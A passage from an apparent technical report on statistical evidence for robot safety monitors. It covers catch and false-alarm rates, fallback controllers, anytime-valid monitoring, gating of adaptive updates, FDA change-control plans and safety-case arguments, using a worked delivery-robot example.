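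Developers can also train a failure predictor on runs labelled as successes or failures, as with some of the task-confidence scores for vision-language-action models, but it may miss kinds of failure that are absent from those runs. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, add that predictors trained directly on data need a lot of it because they have no model of how the system works. The researchers instead learn a range for the probability that the system moves from one state to another. Their monitor uses these ranges to calculate and report the highest possible risk of breaking a safety rule within a set number of steps. For example, suppose a person walking ahead of the delivery robot has a 10% to 30% chance of stopping suddenly in the next second. If a sudden stop would bring the robot too close, the monitor reports a risk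 of 30%. This estimate is cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. The developer also has to list the possible states, and a model without a state for a child running out of an office assigns no risk to that event.

A rule check compares the planned path with explicit limits, such as a minimum distance from people or the stopping distance in the manufacturer's action claim. It misses hazards that no rule covers. If it uses the robot's own list of objects, it will also approve a path through a person whom the detector missed.

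### Catch rate, false alarms and warning time

The catch rate is the share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does. Both should be calculated per run, because a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per decision could affect 45% of trips, as could the same rate of failed decisions.

An alarm must also come early enough to prevent the harm. Warning time is the time between the alarm and when the harm would otherwise happen. The delivery robot needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, a distance it covers in 1.05 seconds at full speed. An alarm with a shorter warning time cannot prevent a collision, so the tester should count that collision as missed.

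Many studies do not apply this condition. Agia counts an alarm at any point in a failing run as a successful detection, and notes that the method detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the delivery robot could travel 21 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable when a robot is stuck at a closed door, but far too long to prevent a collision.

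Agia also tested the monitors on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, with 10 successful and 10 failed runs:

| Monitor in the test by Agia | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

The times are measured from the start of each run, so they do not show how much warning the robot had. The samples are also small. For the combined monitor, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is 74%, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 39%. Agia set STAC's threshold using only 10 successful runs, which by the conformal calculation can support a false-alarm limit of 1 in 11 at best. The calculation gives no limit on missed failures unless the developer also calibrates on failed runs.

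### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips would fail without a monitor. The monitor catches 90% of these failures in time and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 trips, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that would fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Trips that would succeed | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All trips | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

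Undetected failures fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000 trips, but only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, or 15%, are real. At 200 trips a day, staff would respond to about 12 alarms, about 10 of them false. They may start to ignore the alarms, and the catch rate would then no longer show how many failures the system prevents.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor. If the manufacturer improves the robot so that only 0.1% of trips would fail, less than 2% of the same monitor's alarms are real. At the original failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real.

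### Evidence for the catch rate

The false-alarm rate is easy to test because most trips succeed. If the monitor raises no alarms on 59 successful trips, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is just under 5%, and the fleet makes that many trips in a morning.

The catch rate is much harder to test because it can only be measured on failures. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 failures out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If 1% of trips fail, collecting 29 failures takes about 2,900 ordinary trips. Testing the owner's collision limit directly takes 2,995, so the monitor saves almost no testing. Even a monitor that catches 99% of failures has a one in four chance of missing at least one of 29. If the tester decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs 46 failures, or about 4,600 trips.

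The tester must also know whether each trip would have failed without the monitor, and cannot find this out when the robot stops at an alarm. The tester therefore has to record the alarms without letting them affect the robot, and let any failures happen. This may be acceptable for parcels left in the wrong room, but not for collisions with people.

Testers therefore often inject failures, such as by blocking a wheel, hiding an object from the detector or moving a padded dummy into the robot's path. They can produce 29 failures much faster this way, but injected failures may be easier to catch than real ones. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of failures caused by a blocked wheel and 50% of those caused by a person half hidden behind a door frame. If 90% of the injected failures are blocked wheels, the measured catch rate is 90.5%. If the two causes are equally common in use, the true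 rate is 72.5%, and 2.75 trips in 1,000 end in an undetected failure instead of 1. The manufacturer can correct this by weighting the results by cause, but only if it knows how often each cause occurs. Weighting also cannot account for causes that nobody injected.

### Tests on navigation and driving

A monitor's score can rank failures almost perfectly without giving any warning. In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) scored 300 navigation runs in which a vision-language model steered towards a named object. The score is high when the agent does not get steadily closer to the goal, takes detours or keeps reversing its movements. To test the ranking, they accepted runs in order from the lowest score to the highest, calculated the failure rate among the accepted runs at each step, and averaged those rates. With GPT-4o, the average was only 0.0024 above that of a perfect ranking,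 compared with 0.28 for a random ranking and 0.19 for a ranking by how varied the agent's actions were.

However, one part of the score is the share of the starting distance that remains at the end of the run, and a run counts as a success if the agent gets within one metre of the target. If the target starts five metres away, a successful run leaves at most 20% of the distance. This part of the score therefore nearly reveals the outcome, and it is available only after the run ends. Darabi and colleagues report no warning times. They outline a version that would update during the run and trigger a recovery, but they did not test recovery. The delivery robot would also have to estimate its distance from the goal. If its position estimate drifts, it can record steady progress while driving to the wrong door.

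*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested a different kind of monitor on Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model. The model outputs a planned path and a written explanation, such as "change lane to the left because the car ahead is slow". The monitor raises an alarm if the path does not match the stated manoeuvre.

The researchers labelled 150 pairs of explanations and paths from simulated drives. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly because these described the scene wrongly or without visible support. For the other 100 pairs, they compared the path with the explanation and judged its safety:

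| Pairs with a reliable explanation | Safe path | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the explanation | 72 | 2 |
| Path does not match | 19 | 7 |

A mismatch was a useful warning sign, because 27% of mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of matching ones. But even a monitor that detected every mismatch would have missed 2 of the 9 unsafe paths, and 19 of its 26 alarms would have been for safe paths.

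The automatic monitor, which uses a language model as a judge, was less accurate than that. Yu and colleagues measured it by its F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. Four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only the path's coordinates, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when given its position relative to the lane. The lane matters because a path that follows a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates.

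People filtered out the unreliable explanations in the study, which nobody could do in a moving car. If the model wrongly writes that the road is clear and then drives on, its path matches its explanation and the monitor raises no alarm. The check also has little value for a model whose text does not influence its actions. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the text affected the driving of Alpamayo 1.5 but not that of another model, ORION.

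### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot's response to it is safe. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller takes over when the system nears the limits of safe operation. Engineers can verify the simple controller mathematically, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

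Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this design to a car whose learned software may miss obstacles. A separate safety program groups laser measurements into objects without any machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ k·x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for an obstacle of a given height. If the learned software misses such an obstacle, the safety program brakes. Because the basic program also brakes for harmless objects beside the road, Bansal and colleagues built a version that uses the learned software's lane detection to tell which obstacles are in the car's way.

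They tested the car in the CARLA simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the car's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, 10 times for each setting:

| Controller in the test by Bansal and colleagues | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Collisions, obstacle in the next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
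|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| With basic safety program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With safety program and lane detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The safety program prevented every collision, but the car completed no routes when the obstacle was in its lane, partly because each run ended as soon as the car braked to a stop. With the obstacle in the next lane, the basic program stopped the car needlessly in 9 of 10 runs.

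Ten runs without a collision give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the collision rate, so the case for the program depends on its proof. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, that the sensors and brakes work, and that the car stays below the maximum speed. The version with lane detection also needs correct lanes. Lane and obstacle detection depend on the same sensors, and if they fail together, this version can be more dangerous than the basic program. For the delivery robot, the assumption about obstacles would exclude anyone who walks towards it.

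The fallback controller therefore needs its own evidence, and so do needless stops. For the delivery robot,

harmful trips = missed failures + caught failures × share where the fallback fails + false alarms × share where stopping does harm.

In the 1,000-trip example, suppose the robot fails to stop safely in 10% of the caught failures, perhaps because the floor is wet, and 1 needless stop in 100 does harm, perhaps because somebody walking behind the robot trips over it. The total is 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 49.5 × 0.01, or about 2.4 harmful trips in 1,000, more than twice the number of missed failures. To measure these shares, the tester should trigger the fallback in situations where alarms actually occur, because stops from a steady drive down an empty corridor would make the fallback look better than it is.

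### Monitoring that stays valid however long it runs

A monitor checks the robot hundreds of times per trip, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm. Similarly, checking a comparison of two policies after every run adds chances of finding a difference that isn't real. A running measure of evidence like the one in N-SCORE solves the problem in both cases.

The monitor's score M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor that is never negative. If the hypothesis that the system is safe holds, the factor's expected value must be at most 1, given everything observed so far. In its general form, Ville's inequality then states that

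P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Setting the alarm at M = 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the monitor stops when M first reaches 1/α, which happens with probability p. The expected value of M when monitoring ends is still at most 1, but the runs that reach 1/α contribute at least p/α to it, so p cannot exceed α. The steps do not have to be independent, and the monitor needs no calibration runs.

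*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to test a safety argument while the robot is operating. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the system. B must be at least 1 outside the safe area, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If both requirements hold, a system that starts in a state with B = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe area. But developers often learn B from data, and the second requirement may fail in states they did not sample or when conditions change.

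The monitor tests that condition. After each step, it computes

M_new = M_old · (1 + λ · (B_new − B_old)),

where λ determines how strongly the score reacts. The monitor must choose λ before it observes the new state, and λ can be at most 1/B_old, so that the factor cannot be negative. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and λ is 5, M rises from 1 to 1.1. If B then falls to 0.11 with the same λ, M falls to about 1.05. Cao and colleagues increase λ when B has recently been rising and set it to zero when B has been falling.

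One test ran 1,000 trials from each of 1,000 starting states on a simulated system with a valid certificate. With a 5% limit, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. A second test ran the household robot model π0.5 on three robot-arm tasks with injected faults, such as turning every horizontal movement command by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. Six faults, three tasks and 10 starting positions gave 180 runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

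They also varied the alarm threshold over time. A lower threshold early in the run gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee:

| Alarm threshold in the test by Cao and colleagues | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 19 of 180 |

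The best result, 19 instead of 83, therefore comes with a false-alarm limit of 27% instead of 10%, although no fault-free run raised an alarm in this test. Some of the remaining failures happened too fast for any of these thresholds to catch. In the worst cases, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm. So the catch rate depends on how many of the injected faults act quickly.

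The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, not of immediate danger. With the lower early threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, and at least 54 of these would have stayed inside the safe area anyway. In another simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none left the safe area. Conversely, if a valid certificate permits a 2% chance of leaving the area, leaving it is not a reason for an alarm.

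The method also assumes that the monitor has access to the true state of the system. If the delivery robot's detector misses a person, B stays low and the score does not grow. The policy and the certificate must stay fixed during each run. Cao and colleagues reset the score to 1 before the next run.

Because of this reset, the limit applies to each trip separately. A limit of 5% per trip would allow the delivery fleet an average of 10 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the manufacturer would have to divide the 5% among 200 trips, which raises the threshold from 20 to 4,000. If M grows by 10% per step, the alarm then comes after 88 steps instead of 32.

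## Evidence for systems that change while in use

The statistical guarantees for policies and monitors apply only if the system stays fixed. When it adapts at runtime, how much of the evidence still applies depends on what changes and on whether anyone can test the change first.

### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is to a threshold, such as the confidence at which the software accepts a detection. The detector's outputs stay the same, but the software reacts to them differently. A robot can also add examples to a memory that its policy consults. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed, but the policy may act differently because it has new examples to follow. In on-device learning, the robot adjusts the weights as it works, often without anyone supplying correct answers. Finally, the manufacturer can retrain the model elsewhere, test the result and install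 it as a release.

| What changes | Example on the delivery robot | Chance to test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The software accepts detections at 30% confidence instead of 40% | Recalculate detection results from logged confidences |
| Stored examples | Staff steer the robot past a new trolley bay and it keeps the recording | Rerun trips with the larger memory |
| Weights, on the device | The robot retunes its detector to a dim corridor while driving | None, unless the robot waits for approval |
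| Weights, in a release | The manufacturer retrains the policy on last month's trips | Full test of a fixed version |

One system can change in several of these ways. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), a component called the Safety Inspector checks for unsafe behaviour. After validating the inspector's feedback, the system retunes both the inspector and the model that selects the relevant safety rules. It also uses the feedback to add new rules to a store.

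### How updates do harm

A robot can learn from wrong feedback. For example, if staff carry a stuck robot to its destination and the log records a successful trip, retraining on that log rewards whatever got the robot stuck. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. If the log does not record that a fallback intervened, the update may treat the trip as an ordinary success and so weaken the boundary that protected the robot.

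Some robots also need to fail before they can improve. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that compares its predictions with what happens, retrains itself when the errors grow and stops when its performance settles. The robot learns by trial and error and, according to the paper, has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it. This is tolerable if the mistake is dropping a parcel, but not if it is hitting a person.

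A system forgets when it loses an old skill while learning a new one. If the manufacturer retrains the robot on data from two weeks when a conference filled the lobby, the robot may get better at handling crowds but worse at handling glass doors. A test on recent trips could miss this because few of them involved glass doors.

Slow drift is a series of losses, each too small to fail a test. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any update that raises the collision rate by at most 10% over the previous version's rate. A robot that starts at 1 collision in 2,000 trips can then exceed the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000 after eight updates that each met the rule.

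A monitor can also adapt to the fault it is meant to detect. Suppose the robot resets its alarm threshold every night so that 95% of the day's trips stay below it. If the brakes wear out gradually, the monitor's scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and staff still get alarms on 5% of trips.

But adaptation can also make a monitor safer. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated robot arm with a world model, which predicts the results of actions. When the world model was wrong, a fixed filter intervened only after a vase had tilted too far to save. A filter that became more cautious as recent prediction errors grew intervened earlier, and it was significantly safer than two other filters when the test conditions differed more from the model. The nightly threshold, by contrast, makes the robot more tolerant of errors as they grow.

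### Why nightly updates outrun the evidence

The fleet needs 15 days to repeat the 2,995 collision-free trips that support the owner's limit, but a nightly update replaces the model after one day. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on a gate, a shorter test that each update must pass before release.

Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing the gate, independently of the others. After 30 harmful updates, the chance that at least one has passed is

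1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

This counts only harmful updates. If one nightly update in ten is harmful, the gate lets a harmful model into service on 0.5% of nights, which meets the manufacturer's adaptation claim of at most 1 in 100. Over a year, the chance that at least one harmful model enters service is still 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or 84%. An owner who wants a year's protection should ask for a limit per year as well as per update.

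The manufacturer can keep the total risk over 30 gates at 5% by dividing the 5% equally among them. Each stricter gate then requires 6,394 collision-free trips instead of 2,995 and takes 32 days of deliveries.

The adaptation claim is even harder to prove. By the zero-failure formula, proving it requires 299 updates without a harmful release. If the manufacturer spent 15 days testing each released model, the testing would take more than 12 years, even if every test gave the right answer.

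Medical regulators face the same problem with software that learns. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls the gradual decline through successive approvals "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not limit errors across the whole series of updates. Two policies that did limit them kept it under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

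Such limits can fail when the data change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier error limits assume independent data from one unchanging distribution. Methods that allow for change give bounds that are too wide to be useful over realistic periods, and they compare the result only with the best available series of updates, which may itself be poor.

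### Tracking errors without labels

If a robot adapts while driving, nobody can test each new version in advance. The manufacturer could instead track the error rate during use, but that normally requires knowing the correct answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lower limit on the error rate without them, using the model's own uncertainty.

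They studied image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled images. An image counts as uncertain if the highest class probability falls below a threshold. The lower limit is

average error in use ≥ τ · (share uncertain in use − share uncertain but right in the original data),

where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose 3% of the original images were uncertain but right, 20% of images in use are uncertain, and τ is 0.9. The average error in use is then at least 0.9 × 17%, or 15.3%. The monitor raises an alarm when this limit, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

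Adaptation can change a model's uncertainty without changing its error rate. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the model on the same 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and choose a new uncertainty threshold.

One study tested a monitor with four adaptation methods on several sets of images, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 20% limit on the chance of a false alarm. On images with the strongest artificial noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on ordinary images. In another test, a learning rate deliberately set very high soon made the model assign every image to the same class, and the monitor detected this shortly afterwards.

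The method assumes that uncertainty separates right from wrong answers about as well in use as it did originally. More exactly, during use, the share of images on which the model is uncertain but right can exceed the original share by no more than the share of errors that the monitor fails to flag. The assumption held in most tests, but Schirmer and colleagues needed labels to check it. For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, the lower limit was so loose that the monitor missed severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure.

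The absence of an alarm from this monitor is weak evidence of safety. Like other safeguards triggered by uncertainty, the monitor misses errors made with high confidence. Its average also covers the whole period of use, which delays alarms. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 334 steps to pass 15%, even if the monitor has the correct answer for every step. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is also fifty times the owner's entire collision limit.

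### When the monitor and the learner share feedback

A robot can sometimes check its predictions later. If it predicts a person's path for the next three seconds, it can then compare the prediction with the path the person took. The robot could use this comparison both to correct its model and to alert a monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how using the comparison for both purposes can invalidate the monitor's guarantee.

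The experiments used three large forecasting models with fixed weights and five public data series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A small adapter corrected each model's forecasts for the next 96 time steps. The monitor kept a running measure of evidence like the one used for learned barrier certificates. Its 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the forecast errors are exchangeable.

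Consecutive forecasts break this requirement because their outcomes overlap in 95 of 96 time steps. The robot has the same problem. If it records ten positions a second, two consecutive three-second paths share 29 of 30 positions, so one unusual movement affects 30 comparisons in a row.

To isolate the effect, Han and colleagues generated artificial data in which nothing harmful happened, and ran the monitor 60 times for 20,000 steps:

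| Forecast errors in the test by Han and colleagues | False alarms, fixed model | False alarms, learning adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh outcomes for every forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 runs | 1 or 2 of 60 runs |
| Overlapping outcomes | 58 or 59 of 60 runs | 54 or 55 of 60 runs |

The ranges come from repeating the calculation with ties broken at random each time. Using only every 96th forecast, so that outcomes no longer overlap, restores the guarantee for the fixed model but not for the learning adapter.

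On real data, the errors of the fixed models alone triggered the monitor in all 45 runs, because real errors also depend on one another for reasons other than overlap.

Adaptation can also hide a lasting change. When Han and colleagues added such a change to the data, a detector that used the fixed model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector raised no alarms when it used the adapter's errors, because the adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps and its errors looked normal again. The robot's policy might likewise compensate for worn brakes by braking earlier. Its stopping errors would return to normal, but an emergency stop would still take longer than the safety case assumes.

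With feedback that would be available in real use, the adapter's forecasts were worse than the fixed model's in 29 of 30 comparisons, even though its errors looked normal.

The response to an alarm can also do damage. In one set of 450 runs, the system responded by temporarily making the adapter learn faster, and the forecasts went wildly wrong in 60 runs. This fell to 1 run when the response no longer included a reset of the adapter's confidence in what it had learned. Both results come from runs that gave the adapter each outcome immediately, which is impossible in practice. With realistic delays, the forecasts went wildly wrong in 2 runs with the reset and 3 without it. The study covers one adapter and no robots, so its failure rates do not transfer to a delivery fleet, but overlapping outcomes break exchangeability for any monitor of this kind.

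### Limiting task failures while a memory grows

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid these problems by testing complete episodes again after each change. Their robot's weights stay fixed, but it consults a memory of expert demonstrations:

1. At each decision, the robot retrieves the four most similar moments from memory and proposes an action.
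2. A small network predicts how far this action is from what an expert would do. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the robot asks an expert for the action.
3. After a period of use, the system adds the expert's answers to the memory.
4. The developers run new calibration episodes with the larger memory, trying ten thresholds. They count the failures F among N episodes for each one.
5. A threshold passes if P(B ≤ F) ≤ δ / (K · R), where B is the number of failures expected by chance in N episodes at exactly the permitted failure rate, K is the number of thresholds and R the number of rounds, including the first. Among those that pass, the developers choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

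Dividing δ by the number of thresholds and rounds bounds the total risk, so with δ at 5%, the failure rate stays within the limit in every round with at least 95% confidence. The new episodes are essential because the old ones tested a robot with a different memory.

In the LIBERO simulator, Liu and colleagues tested three models on four task sets. The measured success rate reached its target in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case it was 78.9% against a target of 80%, a shortfall they attribute to the limited number of evaluation runs. One model had an average success rate of 72.0% with their method, compared with 65.5% when it requested help equally often but at random moments. As its memory grew, that model succeeded more often and requested help less.

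The target success rates were modest, between 35% and 80%. The robots asked another trained policy, which was always available, for help at 14% to 66% of decisions. If each of the 200 demonstrations set aside for calibration provided one episode, a threshold could qualify for the 80% target only with 25 or fewer failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In evaluation, the three success rates for this target were only 79% to 83%, so the calibration episodes may have been easier.

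The method would be very slow at the owner's limit. With ten thresholds and 30 rounds, each threshold would need 8,696 trips without a collision. The fleet would need 43 days for one threshold and more than a year for all ten, and could then update the memory once.

The three studies protect against different errors:

| Study | What the guarantee limits | Evidence it uses | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
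| Schirmer and colleagues | False alarms about average error | Unlabelled cases in use and 1,000 original labelled cases | Uncertainty still separates right from wrong, and cases are independent |
| Han and colleagues | False alarms about a change in the errors | Outcomes that also train the adapter | The errors are exchangeable, which they were not |
| Liu and colleagues | Task failures after each update | New complete episodes for each round | New episodes are independent and match the next period of use |

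Only the guarantee tested by Liu and colleagues limits failures. The others limit false alarms, so a manufacturer can use monitors with those guarantees to decide when to stop the robot, but not to show that an update is safe.

### A procedure for updates

The manufacturer can reduce the amount of new evidence by controlling the changes:

1. **Bound what may change.** The plan should list each adjustable part and its permitted range. For example, the detection threshold may vary between 20% and 40%, while the emergency brake, the fallback and the alarm threshold stay fixed. The manufacturer can then test several values across the range in advance.
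2. **Keep a frozen reference.** A fixed copy of the last fully tested version should process the same sensor data as the adapting one. Each update should also have to match this copy, not just the previous update, so that small losses cannot add up.
3. **Test on fresh data.** Trips that trained the model, set a threshold or decided an earlier gate do not count. A separate archive of rare situations, such as glass doors, checks for forgetting. Gao and colleagues add that the test must include the monitor, safety filter and fallback, because an update can make them unsuitable even if nobody has changed them.
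4. **Release in stages.** First the new version computes decisions while the old one drives, then it drives on 10% of trips, and finally on all of them.
5. **Define the rollback.** The plan should name the events that trigger a return to the old version, such as any collision, and the person who can order it.

Staging limits the harm a fault causes before someone reacts, although noticing the fault takes just as many trips. Suppose a new version collides on 1% of its trips and staff take two days after the first collision to withdraw it. In full service, it would make 400 more trips in that time and cause about four more collisions. If it handled only 10% of trips, it would make 40 more and cause 0.4 collisions on average.

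Restoring the old weights may not complete a rollback. If the fault came from bad recordings, the robot's memory, its thresholds and any other model trained on those recordings may contain it too. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recording which data went into each component and testing that the rollback removed the fault. They also recommend storing new data separately until someone has checked it.

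The procedure means fewer releases for the delivery fleet. With twelve releases a year and a total risk of 5%, each release needs 5,478 trips without a collision, which would take the fleet about 27 days. A monthly release is therefore close to the fastest schedule that whole-trip evidence can support. The robots would need supervision during those trips, because the version under test has not yet met the limit.

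### When earlier evidence carries over

Evidence from an old version remains useful to the extent that the new one behaves in the same way. Suppose both versions start the same trip under identical conditions. Until their commands first differ, the two trips are identical, so

P(new version collides) ≤ P(old version collides) + P(the versions differ at any point in the trip).

Liu and colleagues use this argument to compare their robot with the expert. It also allows the manufacturer to replay each recorded trip through the new version and check whether the commands ever differ. Until they do, both versions would have driven the robot to the same place, so there is no closed-loop distribution shift. If the policy makes random choices, both versions must use the same random numbers.

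Bounding each term at 1 in 2,000 with 97.5% confidence requires 7,376 recorded trips with no collisions and no differences in the replay. The same recordings can be used to bound both terms, so an operator whose fleet has 37 days of suitable recordings could approve such an update without further driving.

Most retrained policies would fail this test, because even a slightly different speed counts as a difference. A new stored example that affects only one corridor might make the versions differ on 5% of trips. To stay within the second allowance, the collision rate on those trips must then be at most 1 in 100. If the 5% figure is well established, showing this takes 368 collision-free trips that start from situations where the versions differ. Testers save trips only if they can set up those situations, because ordinary driving would take about 7,360 trips to produce 368 of them.

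Wang and colleagues suggest comparing only decisions that matter for safety, such as which paths the robot considers passable. More updates would pass, but the inequality would no longer follow automatically, so the manufacturer would have to show separately that the ignored differences are harmless.

The old trips must also still represent conditions in the building. After a refurbishment, the reliability claim for the earlier version no longer holds, even if the robot returns to that version.

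### Why better performance does not show that safety survived

Wang and colleagues argue that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after the update. For example, an update to the delivery robot might raise the share of successful deliveries from 92% to 95%, but also raise collisions from 1 in 2,000 trips to 1 in 500. A comparison with 80% power needs about 1,060 trips per version to detect the better delivery rate, and about 8,700 to detect the increase in collisions. The fleet would need about five days of driving with the new version to confirm the improvement, but more than six weeks to confirm the harm.

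An improvement can count as evidence if the test measures the harmful event itself. Liu and colleagues count task failures after each update, so their result supports a claim about task failures. It would support a claim about collisions only if every collision counted as a task failure.

### Change plans agreed in advance

US medical device law offers a model for deciding these matters before an update exists. A device maker normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

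The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled device software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts for such a plan:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they are the same on every device;
- a protocol for each change, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

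The law also contains a safeguard against drift. A maker often gets a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the maker may compare the new device only with the version from before the planned changes, so the reference stays fixed.

The robot's manufacturer could put a similar plan in its contract with the building's owner. The plan might permit monthly retraining on checked recordings and threshold changes within the tested range, and specify the number of collision-free trips and the rollback rule for each. A new camera would fall outside the plan and require a new reliability claim. This prevents the manufacturer from relaxing a test after seeing the result, but each new version still needs the required number of collision-free trips, unless replay shows that earlier trips count.

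## Putting the evidence together and judging it

The building's owner must decide whether to let the robots run, based on detector tests, replayed decisions, trip logs and release tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out how each result supports the decision, so that someone other than the manufacturer can check the reasoning.

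### Claims, reasons and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that at most 1 trip in 1,000 on the building's public floors ends in a collision. The manufacturer divides this into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a record can support each one directly. At each step, it explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one and lists the assumptions. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York, has separate symbols for claims, reasons, evidence and assumptions.

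For the delivery robot, the top claim could rest on an inequality. The risk of a collision is at most the risk that perception fails to meet its guarantee plus the risk that the robot collides even though perception meets it. Two more claims concern the tests: that the log contains every collision, and that the tested version is the one in service.

| Link in the robot's safety case | Evidence | What would defeat it |
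|---|---|---|
| If both parts keep their limits, so does the whole robot | The inequality | The two limits use different units, such as frames and trips |
| Perception rarely breaks its promise | Labelled encounters | The encounters all come from quiet corridors |
| The policy is safe with any list the promise allows | Replayed lists | No list has a label that switches between "person" and "coat stand" |
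| The log contains every collision | Tests of the bumper switch | The switch ignores light contact |
| The tested version is in service | A digital fingerprint of the software | Thresholds change on the robot after the check |

*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) calls a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a video of an unlogged collision would. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as a fault in the switch that records collisions would. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because every number in the file can be correct. To find them, an assessor can assume that the evidence is true and try to describe an unsafe robot that would still produce it.

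Removing a defeater can take as much evidence as supporting the original claim. Suppose the assessor doubts that the bumper switch registers every collision and has people watch the video of 300 randomly chosen trips. If they find no unlogged collisions, the 95% upper bound on the share of trips with one is still 1%, ten times the owner's limit. To get the bound down to that limit, they would need to watch 2,995 trips and find none. Otherwise, the manufacturer would need a second sensor that flags every possible contact for them to check.

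Doubts about different links also add up. If each of the five links has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound could be as high as 25%. Removing all doubt about one link only lowers this maximum to 20%. A manufacturer that keeps adding tests where testing is cheap will therefore add evidence to the file without making the top claim much more certain.

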